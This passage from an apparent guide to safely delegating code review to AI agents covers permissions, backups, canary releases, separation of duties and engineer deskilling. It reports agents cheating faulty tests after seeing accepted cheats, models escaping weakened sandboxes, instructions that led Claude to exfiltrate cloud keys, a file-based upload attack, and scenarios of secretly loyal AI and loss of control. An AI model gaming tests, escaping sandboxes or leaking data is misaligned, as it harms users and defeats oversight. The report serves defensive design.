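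### When an approval spreads a fault

A wrong approval can also influence what other agents write later. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade any trick to pass it, such as returning just the test's expected answer, and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't finish the task.

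Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In other experiments, they could read a record of their teammates' work:

| What the agents could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always by rejecting it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat with no label, and a teammate's warning | 20% |
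| An accepted cheat, and the same warning | 82% |

The rows come from separate experiments with one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so small differences between them mean little. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But a rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the test, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw these cheats went on to cheat themselves.

Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid warns that the models' ranking may depend on the task, because Hu and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

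The habit of cheating carried over to new problems, but mostly within one conversation. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one accepted. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure fell to 39%. Starting a new agent for each task may prevent much of the spread.

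Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had a faulty test, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary work. But a code repository is also a record of accepted work, and agents read it before they write. If the shop's reviewer approves a tax calculation that only returns the numbers the tests expect, later agents may treat that as accepted practice. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, which is close to what StrongDM does. Keeping rejected changes where other agents can't read them might also help, though Vaid hasn't tested that.

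### Which parts of review to hand over

Agents are a good replacement for some of what human reviewers do and a poor one for the rest:

| What review does | How well agents do it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finds coding mistakes | Well | They read every line and can run the code, though they still miss many faults |
| Enforces written standards | Well | Cloudflare's agent applies more than 60 documents to each change |
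| Leaves a record | Well | An agent can log its reasons, provided the log names the agent and not an employee |
| Catches problems outside the code it can see | Badly | The agent lacks the information unless someone supplies it |
| Spreads knowledge and shared ownership | Badly | An approval by an agent means one fewer person has read the code |
| Stops bad designs | Untested | Cloudflare reviews designs early but hasn't reported whether they improve |
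| Trains junior developers | Untested | Agents give plenty of comments, but nobody has measured the learning |
| Deters careless changes | Untested | Vaid's agents cheated even after seeing a cheat rejected, but people may react differently |
| Stops malicious changes | Untested as a replacement | Agents find security faults well, but an attacker may be able to mislead them |

Monperrus would still have people review changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. That exception is sensible but hard to apply. At the shop, the rename looked routine to everyone except the reviewer who remembered the shipping labels, so nobody would have known to send it to her.

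Before it hands over the job, the shop can find out how often the agent would approve harmful changes that its reviewer would stop. Datadog tested its agent on changes that people had wrongly let through. The shop should also test its agent on the harmful changes that the reviewer stopped last year, in their original form and without her comments. Any that the agent approves would have reached the next check, or the customers, without her.

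## Setting limits that hold whoever approves the change

Every approver, human or agent, misses some harmful changes. A company can reduce the damage with safeguards that work even when nobody notices the problem. An agent with no access to the production database can't delete it, however carelessly someone approves its work.

According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission requests, and paid less attention the more requests they saw. An automatic approver that can decide for them still lets through about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent does more than the user wanted. Anthropic has put most of its engineering effort into restricting what its agents can access.

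A team can usually start by tightening permissions, because that takes little new software. It can then make deletions and releases easier to reverse, and require a second person's approval for the few changes that are still dangerous.

### A separate identity for each agent

An agent that works through a developer's account can do everything the developer can, and the log records its actions under the developer's name. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six security agencies from five countries wrote together, recommends giving each agent its own identity and keys. The company should also keep a register of approved agents and refuse access to any agent that isn't on it.

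Each key should allow only what the task needs and expire when the task ends. At the online shop, the coding agent's key could let it read the repository and propose changes, while only the release system could run a migration. If the agent found an old key in an unrelated file, as the agent at PocketOS did, the key would no longer work.

Keeping the keys away from the agent is safer still. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code routine-looking instructions that included reading the colleague's cloud keys and sending them to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. Checking the agent's actions against the user's wishes wouldn't have helped, because the request came from the user. Anthropic concludes that only limits on access to files and network connections would have stopped the leak.

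It isn't settled whether an agent should have its own permissions or inherit those of the person directing it. Anthropic expects a blend of the two. A cautious version would let the agent do only what both it and that person are permitted to do. Then a junior employee couldn't use a powerful agent to reach the payroll, and an administrator's agent wouldn't gain the administrator's powers.

The agent must also be unable to loosen its own limits. OpenAI (2026) sets some of the rules for its coding agent centrally, so employees can't override them. That agent may inspect live servers without asking, for example, but needs approval to contact an unfamiliar internet address. If the shop keeps rules like these in its repository, it should stop agents from editing the files that contain them. Otherwise, an ordinary pull request could remove a limit.

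### No path from test to production

Agents need somewhere to make mistakes. The shop can give them a test system in a separate cloud account, with invented customer data, no production keys and no network connection to the live database. Only the release system should be able to move a change from the test system to the live one.

A team shouldn't assume this separation works. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which Claude models got into other organizations' real systems. The models' instructions described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it online. Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed the fourth.

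An agent's false belief that its actions have no real effects is particularly dangerous because it gives the agent a reason to be bold. The shop could run a small program in the test system that tries to connect to the production database every hour and raises an alarm if it succeeds.

### How often agents cross a weak boundary

Anthropic has measured what its models do when they can get past a boundary. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Something outside the sandbox, such as a password or a file, would help the model finish the task.

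*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from two evaluations. In one, with more than 1,800 scenarios, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, did so in 3.1%. In the other, Siren, Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models still reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios. But they used what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed in only 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5.

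This is a large improvement, but the boundary is still needed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a week, and that in 1% of them the sandbox has a hole and something tempting lies outside. At the measured rates, Mythos 5 would use the hole 39 times a week and Mythos 5.2 about 3 times. If the company then fixed nine in ten of the holes, Mythos 5.2 would use one about once every three weeks.

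The real rates could be quite different, because Anthropic ran the models without the safeguards in its products. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the results don't measure the risk in ordinary use. Anthropic also doesn't fully know why its newer models behave better, so a company can't be sure that the next model will too.

The models may also behave better because they suspect they are being tested. In a different set of Anthropic's tests, a judge found that Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic hardly estimates how much this awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

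The models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when their instructions described it and listed six rules, such as stopping to report when the task needed something the model didn't have. Removing deadlines and warnings about cost made little difference. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, cut the rate by 23 to 26 percentage points in five of the six models. So telling an agent that it has full control of a server is probably unwise.

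Faisal concludes that clear rules are more effective than any technical barrier. The test can't show that, because every sandbox in it had a security flaw. According to 杨, Anthropic itself says that instructions and similar measures are no substitute for properly configuring and repairing the sandbox.

### Deletion that takes effect later

Some agents will have permission to delete data, and eventually one will delete the wrong thing. With delayed deletion, the system hides the table or disk at once but keeps its contents for a fixed period so someone can restore them. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway chose a period of 48 hours.

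That is rather short for a company that closes at weekends. If an agent deletes a table at six on Friday evening, the data is gone for good at six on Sunday, before anyone returns to work. Seven days would cover a long weekend and leave a few working days for someone to notice. The main cost is storage. European privacy law normally gives a company a month to respond when a customer asks it to erase their data, so a week's delay shouldn't prevent compliance.

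The key used to request a deletion must not be able to shorten the delay. Otherwise, an agent trying to free disk space might delete a table and then empty the bin. The system should also notify someone who knows what the data is for, since the delay is useless if nobody hears about the deletion in time.

Delayed deletion doesn't help when a change overwrites data, as when the shop's migration blanked the flat numbers. The team then needs a backup.

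### Backups under another account

At both PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, a single command deleted the database and every recent backup the customer could see. The shop can avoid this by sending its backups to a second cloud account with a different administrator. The production system can add new backups there but can't change or delete existing ones. Many storage services can also lock a file until a chosen date, and in the strictest mode not even an administrator can delete it before then.

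No agent that works on production should have a key to the second account. If another agent checks the backups, it needs permission only to read them. The team can test this by trying to delete a dummy backup with the most powerful key that any agent has.

If the shop takes 1,000 orders a minute during its yearly sale and backs up once an hour, it could lose up to 60,000 orders. Databases keep a log of every change, and continuously copying that log to the second account can cut the loss to perhaps a minute's orders. To recover, the team restores the last full backup and replays the log up to the moment before the mistake.

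### Canary release with automatic rollback

Canary release limits how many customers a fault reaches before anyone knows about it. Suppose a new version of the checkout breaks 10% of orders, the shop takes 1,000 orders a minute, and the team needs 20 minutes to notice:

- If every customer gets the new version, the shop loses 1,000 × 10% × 20, or 2,000 orders.
- If 1% of customers get it, the new version handles 10 orders a minute, and the shop loses 10 × 10% × 20, or 20 orders.

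The team may take longer to notice the fault in the canary, because it breaks only one order a minute instead of 100. But the canary would have to run for 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours, before it broke as many orders as the full release.

A program can detect the fault sooner than a person can. Suppose 1% of orders normally fail for other reasons, and the release system restores the old version as soon as 5 of the latest 100 canary orders have failed. With the fault, about 11% of orders fail, so the fifth failure comes after about 46 orders, or less than five minutes. With a healthy version, the chance of 5 failures in any given 100 orders is about 0.3%, so the team will get an occasional false alarm.

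Small faults are much harder to detect this way. If the new version breaks only 0.5% of orders, the failure rate rises from 1% to about 1.5%. The program would need roughly 6,000 orders to detect that rise nine times in ten without many false alarms. A full release handles that many orders in six minutes, while a 1% canary takes ten hours.

Either way, the fault breaks about 30 orders before the program detects it. The canary still helps if people then take 20 minutes to respond, because in that time a full release would break another 100 orders and the canary only one. The shop might therefore start at 1%, where serious faults show up within minutes, and go to 10% after half an hour to look for smaller ones.

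A canary can't contain a change to a shared database, such as the renamed column. It also won't reveal a fault in the monthly invoices until the end of the month. Automatic rollback works only if the old version is safe to run, which wasn't the case at Knight Capital.

### What auditors mean by separation of duties

For the riskiest changes, the shop should also require a second approver. The approver's judgment can fail, but the release system can enforce the requirement by blocking any such change that lacks the second approval and requiring a new approval if anyone edits the change afterwards. After its outages, Amazon reportedly required two reviewers for changes to about 335 systems.

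In some companies, auditors already expect something like this. Three sets of rules come up most often:

- The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 makes managers of US-listed companies assess their controls over financial reporting. It doesn't mention code review. In practice, auditors ask who can change the programs that produce the accounts, and usually expect that the person who writes a change can't also put it into production. They pick a sample of changes and look for a record of testing and approval.
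- PCI DSS is the security standard for businesses that handle payment cards. It calls for separate roles in test and production, so that only reviewed and approved changes go live. If people review the code by hand, the reviewer can't be its author and must know about secure coding, and management must approve the result. The standard also allows automated code review.
- AC-5 is an entry in the catalogue of security controls that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes for federal agencies. It tells an organization to write down which duties of individuals it needs to separate, and to set access permissions accordingly. The aim is to make it hard for anyone to abuse their access without an accomplice.

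All three assume that a change has a human author. NIST is working on versions of its controls for single agents and for groups of agents, but NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, last updated in October 2026, offers only a concept paper and an outline for a different kind of AI. (The name follows a presidential order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use.)

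The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies go further, recommending that agents have separate roles, such as reading data and taking action. They also recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. But they don't say whether that person may be the one who gave the agent its task.

### Who is the second party?

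If a developer asks an agent for a change and then approves the agent's pull request, the two should count as one party, even though the log shows two identities and the change may appear to satisfy the rule. Otherwise, the developer could ask for code that sends refunds to his own bank account and approve it without anyone else's help, which is what AC-5 exists to prevent.

Two copies of one model are also a poor pair of approvers, because they share blind spots and are likely to be misled by the same hidden instruction. Using a different model for the second agent doesn't help against fraud if the same developer can change both agents' instructions.

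A useful test is to ask whether one person could get a harmful change into production alone:

| Who writes the change | Who approves it | Could one person do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer | A colleague | No |
| An agent, at a developer's request | The same developer | Yes |
| An agent, at a developer's request | A second agent that the developer can configure | Yes |
| An agent, at a developer's request | An agent that only another team can configure | Only by misleading the second agent |
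| An agent, at a developer's request | A colleague who had no part in the request | No |
| An agent that runs on a schedule | The person who set up the schedule | Yes |

The fourth arrangement may be acceptable for some changes. An auditor could reasonably treat the second agent as an automated control, like a compulsory test, and ask who can alter its instructions and how the company knows it works. Without clearer guidance, the company should get its auditor's view before it starts using the arrangement. By default, Meta avoids the question by excluding code covered by financial-reporting law from automatic approval.

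Requiring a second person's approval makes fraud harder, because fraud then takes two people. It gives less protection against honest mistakes, because the second person can still approve without reading.

### Sorting changes by risk

If the shop applied every safeguard to every change, its developers would spend most of their time waiting. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests classifying an agent's actions by their potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. It adds that people, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

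A change belongs in the highest class if the team could not undo it within an hour without restoring a backup, or if a canary release would not keep a fault away from most customers. Any change to payments, access permissions, the release system or the limits themselves also belongs there. The shop should sort changes by the files and systems they touch, because a description such as "tidy up column name" can make a dangerous change sound harmless.

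These are invented figures for a team with 120 changes a week:

| Class | Typical changes | What each change must pass | Wait per change | Changes a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Help pages, tests, styling | Automated tests, an agent's review, a short canary release | 30 minutes | 90 |
| Medium | Ordinary code that the team can quickly reverse | The same, plus one person who didn't request it and a longer canary release | 6 hours | 24 |
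| High | Deleting data, changing shared tables, payments, permissions | Two people who didn't request it, a recent backup that someone has restored, a day's wait | 24 hours | 6 |

The average wait is just under three hours. If a careful review takes 45 minutes, the reviewers need 27 hours a week between them. If every change were in the high class, the average wait would be 24 hours and the reviewers would need 180 hours a week, so they would probably start skimming.

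The classes also give developers a reason to choose safer methods. Renaming the orders column in one step is a high-risk change. If the team renames it gradually, most of the code releases are medium-risk. Deleting the old column is still high-risk, but it isn't urgent by then.

Urgent repairs need a faster route. An on-call engineer could get a key that skips the wait, expires after an hour and alerts the rest of the team, and a colleague could review the change the next day. The key shouldn't allow anyone to remove backups or shorten the deletion delay, because an emergency repair can also destroy data, as it did when GitLab lost its database.

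CNCF (2026), a foundation that oversees open-source cloud software, predicts, without offering data, that agents will prepare the remaining human reviews by giving the reviewer a risk score and a recommendation. This would save time, but a reviewer who first sees "low risk, approve" may look less hard for reasons to refuse.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A company whose agents write migrations has gone beyond that advice, so it is more important that its limits on high-risk changes are effective.

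### What fixed limits can't catch

A limit blocks only what someone thought to forbid. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could contact only approved internet addresses, which had to include Anthropic's own. An outside report showed that a malicious file could get Claude to upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The filter allowed the upload because it checked only the address. Anthropic now blocks requests that don't carry the session's own access token, and advises treating an approved address as permission to use everything available there.

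A filter Anthropic had written itself failed, while the standard isolation software around it held. A company that builds its own deletion delay or access filter should expect faults in it, and would usually do better with a widely used product.

Isolation can also hide what an agent is doing. Anthropic's Cowork ran inside a virtual machine, which separated the agent from the rest of the user's computer but also prevented customers' security software from monitoring it. Anthropic lets administrators collect logs afterwards, but admits this isn't the same as monitoring the agent live.

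Fixed limits are least useful against a bad change that is permitted and technically correct. Suppose a manager asks an agent to increase the number of completed orders, and the agent removes the delivery charge. The agent has permission to edit the checkout, the team could reverse the change in minutes, and more orders than usual succeed in the canary release. The full release goes ahead, and the shop loses money on every parcel until someone who knows the delivery costs checks the accounts.

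## Keeping people who understand the system and can refuse

The shop in the last example eventually finds its missing delivery charge because someone there still knows what a delivery costs. Many companies that hand work to agents plan to keep a few such people to call on when something goes wrong. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why that plan can fail.

### The work that automation leaves

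Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the human operator. The operator then has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over from automation is harder than running the plant on a normal day, because something unusual has already gone wrong. The operator has also had less practice than before the plant was automated. Someone who has only monitored a process for a few years may control it like a beginner. Classroom training doesn't solve this, because people learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing what happens, and they forget what they don't use.

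The operator also doesn't know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An engineer called at two in the morning doesn't have that time, and an agent may have changed the system a dozen times since she last looked at it.

Automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. If an agent restarts the shop's checkout every time it runs out of memory, people may not notice the underlying fault until restarting no longer helps.

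The first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand. Bainbridge described them as "riding on their skills", which later operators couldn't be expected to have. Most senior engineers who supervise agents today are in the same position as those first supervisors, since they learned to program without agents.

Her short paper argues from experience and earlier studies, without new measurements. Researchers have since tested parts of the argument with AI.

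### Learning something new with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two small tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had access to an AI chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI.

The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the experiment. The gap is 15 to 17 percentage points in the paper itself. The AI group wasn't significantly faster. The gap was widest on debugging questions, probably because people without AI had run into more errors (typically three, compared with one for those using AI) and had to fix them.

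Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants who let it write everything finished fastest, in about 20 minutes, and scored 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own methods, so the better learners may have asked better questions.

More than half of the participants had at least seven years' experience, and the group without AI did better at every level of experience. So the result probably applies to senior engineers using an unfamiliar tool. It doesn't show that they lose skills they already have. The experiment lasted about an hour, and participants had no reason to remember the library afterwards. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning further because they require even less of the user, but they didn't test one. The study was done at Anthropic,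 so the finding at least runs against the company's commercial interest.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) similarly found that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse than others once the help was gone. People also asked more often when help cost less.

### How Anthropic's own engineers work

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). They said they used Claude in about 60% of their work.

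Many employees now took their questions to Claude before asking a colleague. One put the share of questions at 80% to 90%. About half said they worked with their teams as much as before, but a senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues came to him less often. He added that they got better answers and learned faster.

Several engineers worried about losing what they used to learn by accident. Someone who tracks down a difficult bug by hand reads a lot of irrelevant code and learns more about how the system works, whereas Claude goes straight to the problem. The study describes a "paradox of supervision", in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose them by relying on it. Others weren't concerned. One admitted that his skills were fading but thought he could get them back if he needed them.

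These opinions are relevant because they come from experienced engineers, but nobody tested the engineers' skills. The answers weren't anonymous, and people with strong views about Claude were probably more likely to reply. In 2025, more than half of the respondents said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. The models have improved a lot since then, so engineers today may be getting much less practice than those in the study.

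### Doctors who had decades of practice

The best-known evidence that experts lose existing skills comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. In late 2021, the centers introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others.

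The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI. In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of 648. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

This wasn't a randomized comparison. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the season, a longer trend or a different mix of patients could also explain the drop.

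A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The difference could easily be chance, but the margin of error also allows for a drop to about 23%, so the trial can't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

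Both studies may be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the time of the final measurement, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI. An engineer who uses an agent most days and has to work without it during an outage is more like the Polish doctors.

Even so, spotting a polyp on a moving image is a different skill from working out why a database has stopped responding, so the evidence of lost skills is little more than a reason to check whether experienced engineers are losing theirs. There is stronger evidence that they learn less about new things, and in a company where agents change the system every day, much of the system is new.

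### Comprehension debt

Comprehension debt is the growing part of a system that works but nobody in the organization understands. It existed before AI, and an example is the old trading function that Knight Capital had never deleted.

Agents can build up this debt much faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shop's system has 200,000 lines of code and that someone on the team understands each part. Agents add 5,000 lines a week, and people read 1,000 of them carefully. After 50 weeks, the system has 450,000 lines, and nobody has carefully read 200,000 of them, or 44%.

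Whether this debt matters depends on how well agents repair faults. For most faults, the explanations on demand that Monperrus proposes are probably good enough. The debt becomes a serious problem when the agent can't find the fault, when its explanation is wrong, or when the company can't use the agent, for example because its provider is also down or because the team suspects it caused the incident and has to revoke its keys.

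Suppose the shop used to have 20 outages a year, each lasting an hour. Agents now fix 18 of them in 20 minutes each. The other two need people:

| Invented example | 18 ordinary outages | 2 difficult outages | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 18 hours | 2 hours | 20 hours |
| Agents, with people who still know the system | 6 hours | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Agents, with people who have to learn it during the outage | 6 hours | 20 hours | 26 hours |

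In the last row, the typical outage is two thirds shorter than before, but customers wait longer over the year. A manager who looks at the median repair time will think everything is going well.

There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports that coding agents have moved the main bottleneck to debugging, understanding and maintaining code. Undo, which sells debugging tools, paid for the survey.

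### Where the next experts come from

A company can rely on its current experts for years. If it has ten engineers who could lead a recovery and loses a tenth of those remaining each year, it will still have about six after five years, even if it trains no one. By the time the shortage is obvious, it may need another five years to train replacements.

If agents write and review the code, junior developers may miss the practice and corrections that used to train them. But they could also learn faster, as the senior engineer at Anthropic believed, because an agent will answer questions at any hour.

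AI seems to help some people practice and let others avoid it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly. There was no such pattern among users who had reached the major international contests, where AI is forbidden. The study's explanation is that these contests select people who use AI to practice more effectively and exclude those who use it to avoid practicing.

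A company might learn more about a junior's progress from an occasional exercise without AI than from the work he delivers, because someone who has learned nothing can produce as much finished code as someone who has learned a lot. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes this point about the whole economy, noting that records of AI use show how people apply the skills they have but not whether they form new ones. It also says that nobody has yet shown that AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

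### Someone who can say no

An employee who understands a system can also refuse to misuse it. Suppose the head of the online shop wants to delete some order records before a tax inspection. He has to ask the database administrator, who may refuse, stall or report him. He may never ask because he expects her to refuse, which is an implicit check too.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes the loss of this check on a much larger scale. People who seize power illegally have always needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials, some of whom can refuse. If AI systems can do the same work and obey whoever is in charge, a leader no longer needs anyone's consent. The systems could also be secretly loyal to a particular person, such as someone who influenced their training.

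The argument is about governments, armies and AI companies, but it also applies to the shop. If an agent with access to the orders table does what the owner says, the owner can have the records deleted without involving another person.

The usual reply is that developers can train agents to refuse, which Davidson and colleagues themselves recommend. An agent doesn't depend on a salary, so a manager can't frighten it by threatening to fire it. It can also log every instruction word for word, whereas a manager who wants an employee to do something illegal will probably ask in person, leaving no written record.

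Human refusal is unreliable. According to the facts Volkswagen accepted in its 2017 US guilty plea, engineers objected in about 2006 to software that cheated on emissions tests, and a supervisor told them to continue and not get caught. In 2015, an employee finally disobeyed instructions and told regulators about the software.

Agents sometimes refuse when they should. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time instead of cheating. But an agent can only refuse an instruction it recognizes as harmful. Claude nearly always complied in Anthropic's test with the stolen cloud keys, where the instructions looked routine. "Delete orders older than March" would also look routine to anyone who didn't know that the inspectors were coming in April.

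An agent's refusal is also easier to get around, because someone can ask again in a new conversation, whereas the administrator would remember the earlier requests. If an agent refuses an order 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who starts ten new conversations has a 65% chance of getting it to agree at least once.

Adding more AI agents to an approval process raises the chance of a refusal less than adding more people does. If a plan needs ten employees, and each independently has a 20% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 89%. Ten copies of one model with the same instructions will tend to decide alike, so the chance that at least one refuses may stay close to 20%. Whoever controls the agents can also change their instructions or switch to a more obedient model.

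Training agents to refuse is still worthwhile, especially for plainly illegal orders, and a trained agent may do better than a frightened employee. But it doesn't replace a person who knows the circumstances and can speak to someone outside the company. The agent's log is useful only if the person who gave the order can't delete it, so the shop should keep a copy in the separate account that holds its backups.

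### How a safety-conscious company could lose control

A company that builds AI has more to lose than a shop. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) examines a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims.

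The six reviewers looked for ways harm could still happen. In one, the model has no bad aims. Teams first use it for small jobs such as writing tests. It does them well, so they give it harder work and check it less. Eventually it writes most new software, possibly including the tools that test models for safety and the systems that monitor them. People no longer understand these tools well enough to notice a fault or step in. The reviewers call this a functional loss of control.

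They consider this highly plausible without strong oversight, because organizations in other industries have drifted the same way. They present it as a scenario and don't report that it has happened at DeepMind. They had little contact with the company and didn't know in detail how it supervises its models, which was one of their criticisms.

The safety case relied partly on DeepMind's argument that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers replied that AI works faster and at a larger scale, that its errors are more alike, and that it may produce more work than people can check. They also cited Knight Capital, where one faulty release caused serious damage without anyone hiding anything.

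If the drift does occur, it would also make engineers less able to refuse. An engineer who no longer understands a monitoring system won't recognize that an instruction disables part of it.

### What it costs to keep these people

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, and recommended simulators where this was impossible. She knew of one plant where operators switched to manual at night without permission, unless a manager was there. Similarly, some of Anthropic's engineers occasionally solve a problem without Claude to stay sharp.

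The shop's equivalent is a rehearsed recovery without agents. Four times a year, the team takes away the agents' keys on a copy of the system, introduces a fault and has people find it, restore last night's backup and get the checkout working. If no agent has a key to the backup account, people need this practice anyway. The fault should be different each time, and the people repairing it shouldn't know what it is beforehand. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can rehearse an unknown fault, but people can practice working one out from limited information. Written instructions alone won't prepare them, because somebody has to fill the gaps when the instructions don't fit.

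Each critical component should also have two named owners who read its important changes and can explain how it fails. The company should write down who may stop the component. Barrett and colleagues distinguish the person who gives an AI system its task from the person who reviews its output and the person who can block it or take it offline. In a small team, all three can easily be the same developer.

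Finally, juniors need to do some work that agents could do faster. Each week they might fix a real but harmless bug by hand, using an agent only for explanations, and then go through the fix with a senior engineer.

These are invented figures for a team of 15, five of them juniors, who together work 600 hours a week:

| Practice | Calculation | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery without agents | 6 people, half a day, 4 times a year | 2 |
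| Named owners | 12 components, 2 owners each, 1 hour a week | 24 |
| Work reserved for learning | 5 juniors for 4 hours, plus 1 hour of a senior's time for each | 25 |

That comes to 51 hours, or 8.5% of the team's time. No study seems to have measured how much these practices shorten software outages, so a company that doesn't have time for all of them should probably start with the rehearsals. They take the least time and show whether the other two are necessary. If the team restores the checkout in an hour, it knows the system better than it feared.

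Keeping someone who can refuse takes little time, but that person needs some authority. The company could require a second key for deleting records or turning off logs, and give it to someone the owner can't dismiss alone. The keyholder needs a direct line to the auditor or the board, and the agents' refusals should also go there automatically. She will sometimes delay an order that turns out to be legal, and the company has to accept the delay without punishing her.

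## Measuring whether the new arrangement is safer

A company that has handed over an approval, and paid for the limits and rehearsals around it, still has to find out whether its customers are safer. To do this, it must know how often things went wrong before the handover. It should start keeping records at least six months earlier, because people can't reconstruct them accurately afterwards.

### What to record

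The online shop would need these figures for both periods:

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Change failure rate | Changes that caused an incident, a rollback or an urgent fix, divided by all changes released | Splitting one change into three lowers the rate |
| Number and size of incidents | Orders lost in each incident, with the total and the largest | A simple count treats a misspelled label and a deleted table alike |
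| Time to recover | From the first affected customer until normal service | A good median can hide one very long outage |
| Faults found after release | Every fault, with the date of the change that introduced it | Recent changes look good because nobody has found their faults yet |
| Near misses | Harmful changes that a check, a canary release or plain luck stopped | A rise can mean more danger or better reporting |

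The size of incidents matters because a few usually cause most of the damage. During its bad week in March, Amazon lost about fifty times as many orders in one incident as in another, though each added one to the incident count.

Faults can take months to appear. McIntosh and colleagues counted defects for six months after each release, which is a reasonable period for the shop too. The shop should also record how risky each change was and which version of the agent approved it. If it switches to a new model halfway through, it is measuring two arrangements.

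The first months may be unusual. DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) summarizes a May report in which DORA describes a dip in productivity during the first one to three months after a company adopts AI. The shop could report those months separately, but it shouldn't discard them, because customers also suffer from failures while a team is learning.

### Why the failure rate can mislead

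Suppose the shop used to release 200 changes a week and 5% of them failed. After the handover, it releases 600 a week and 4% fail. The failure rate has fallen by a fifth, but failures have risen from 10 a week to 24. To keep failures at 10 a week, the shop would have to cut the rate to 1.7%.

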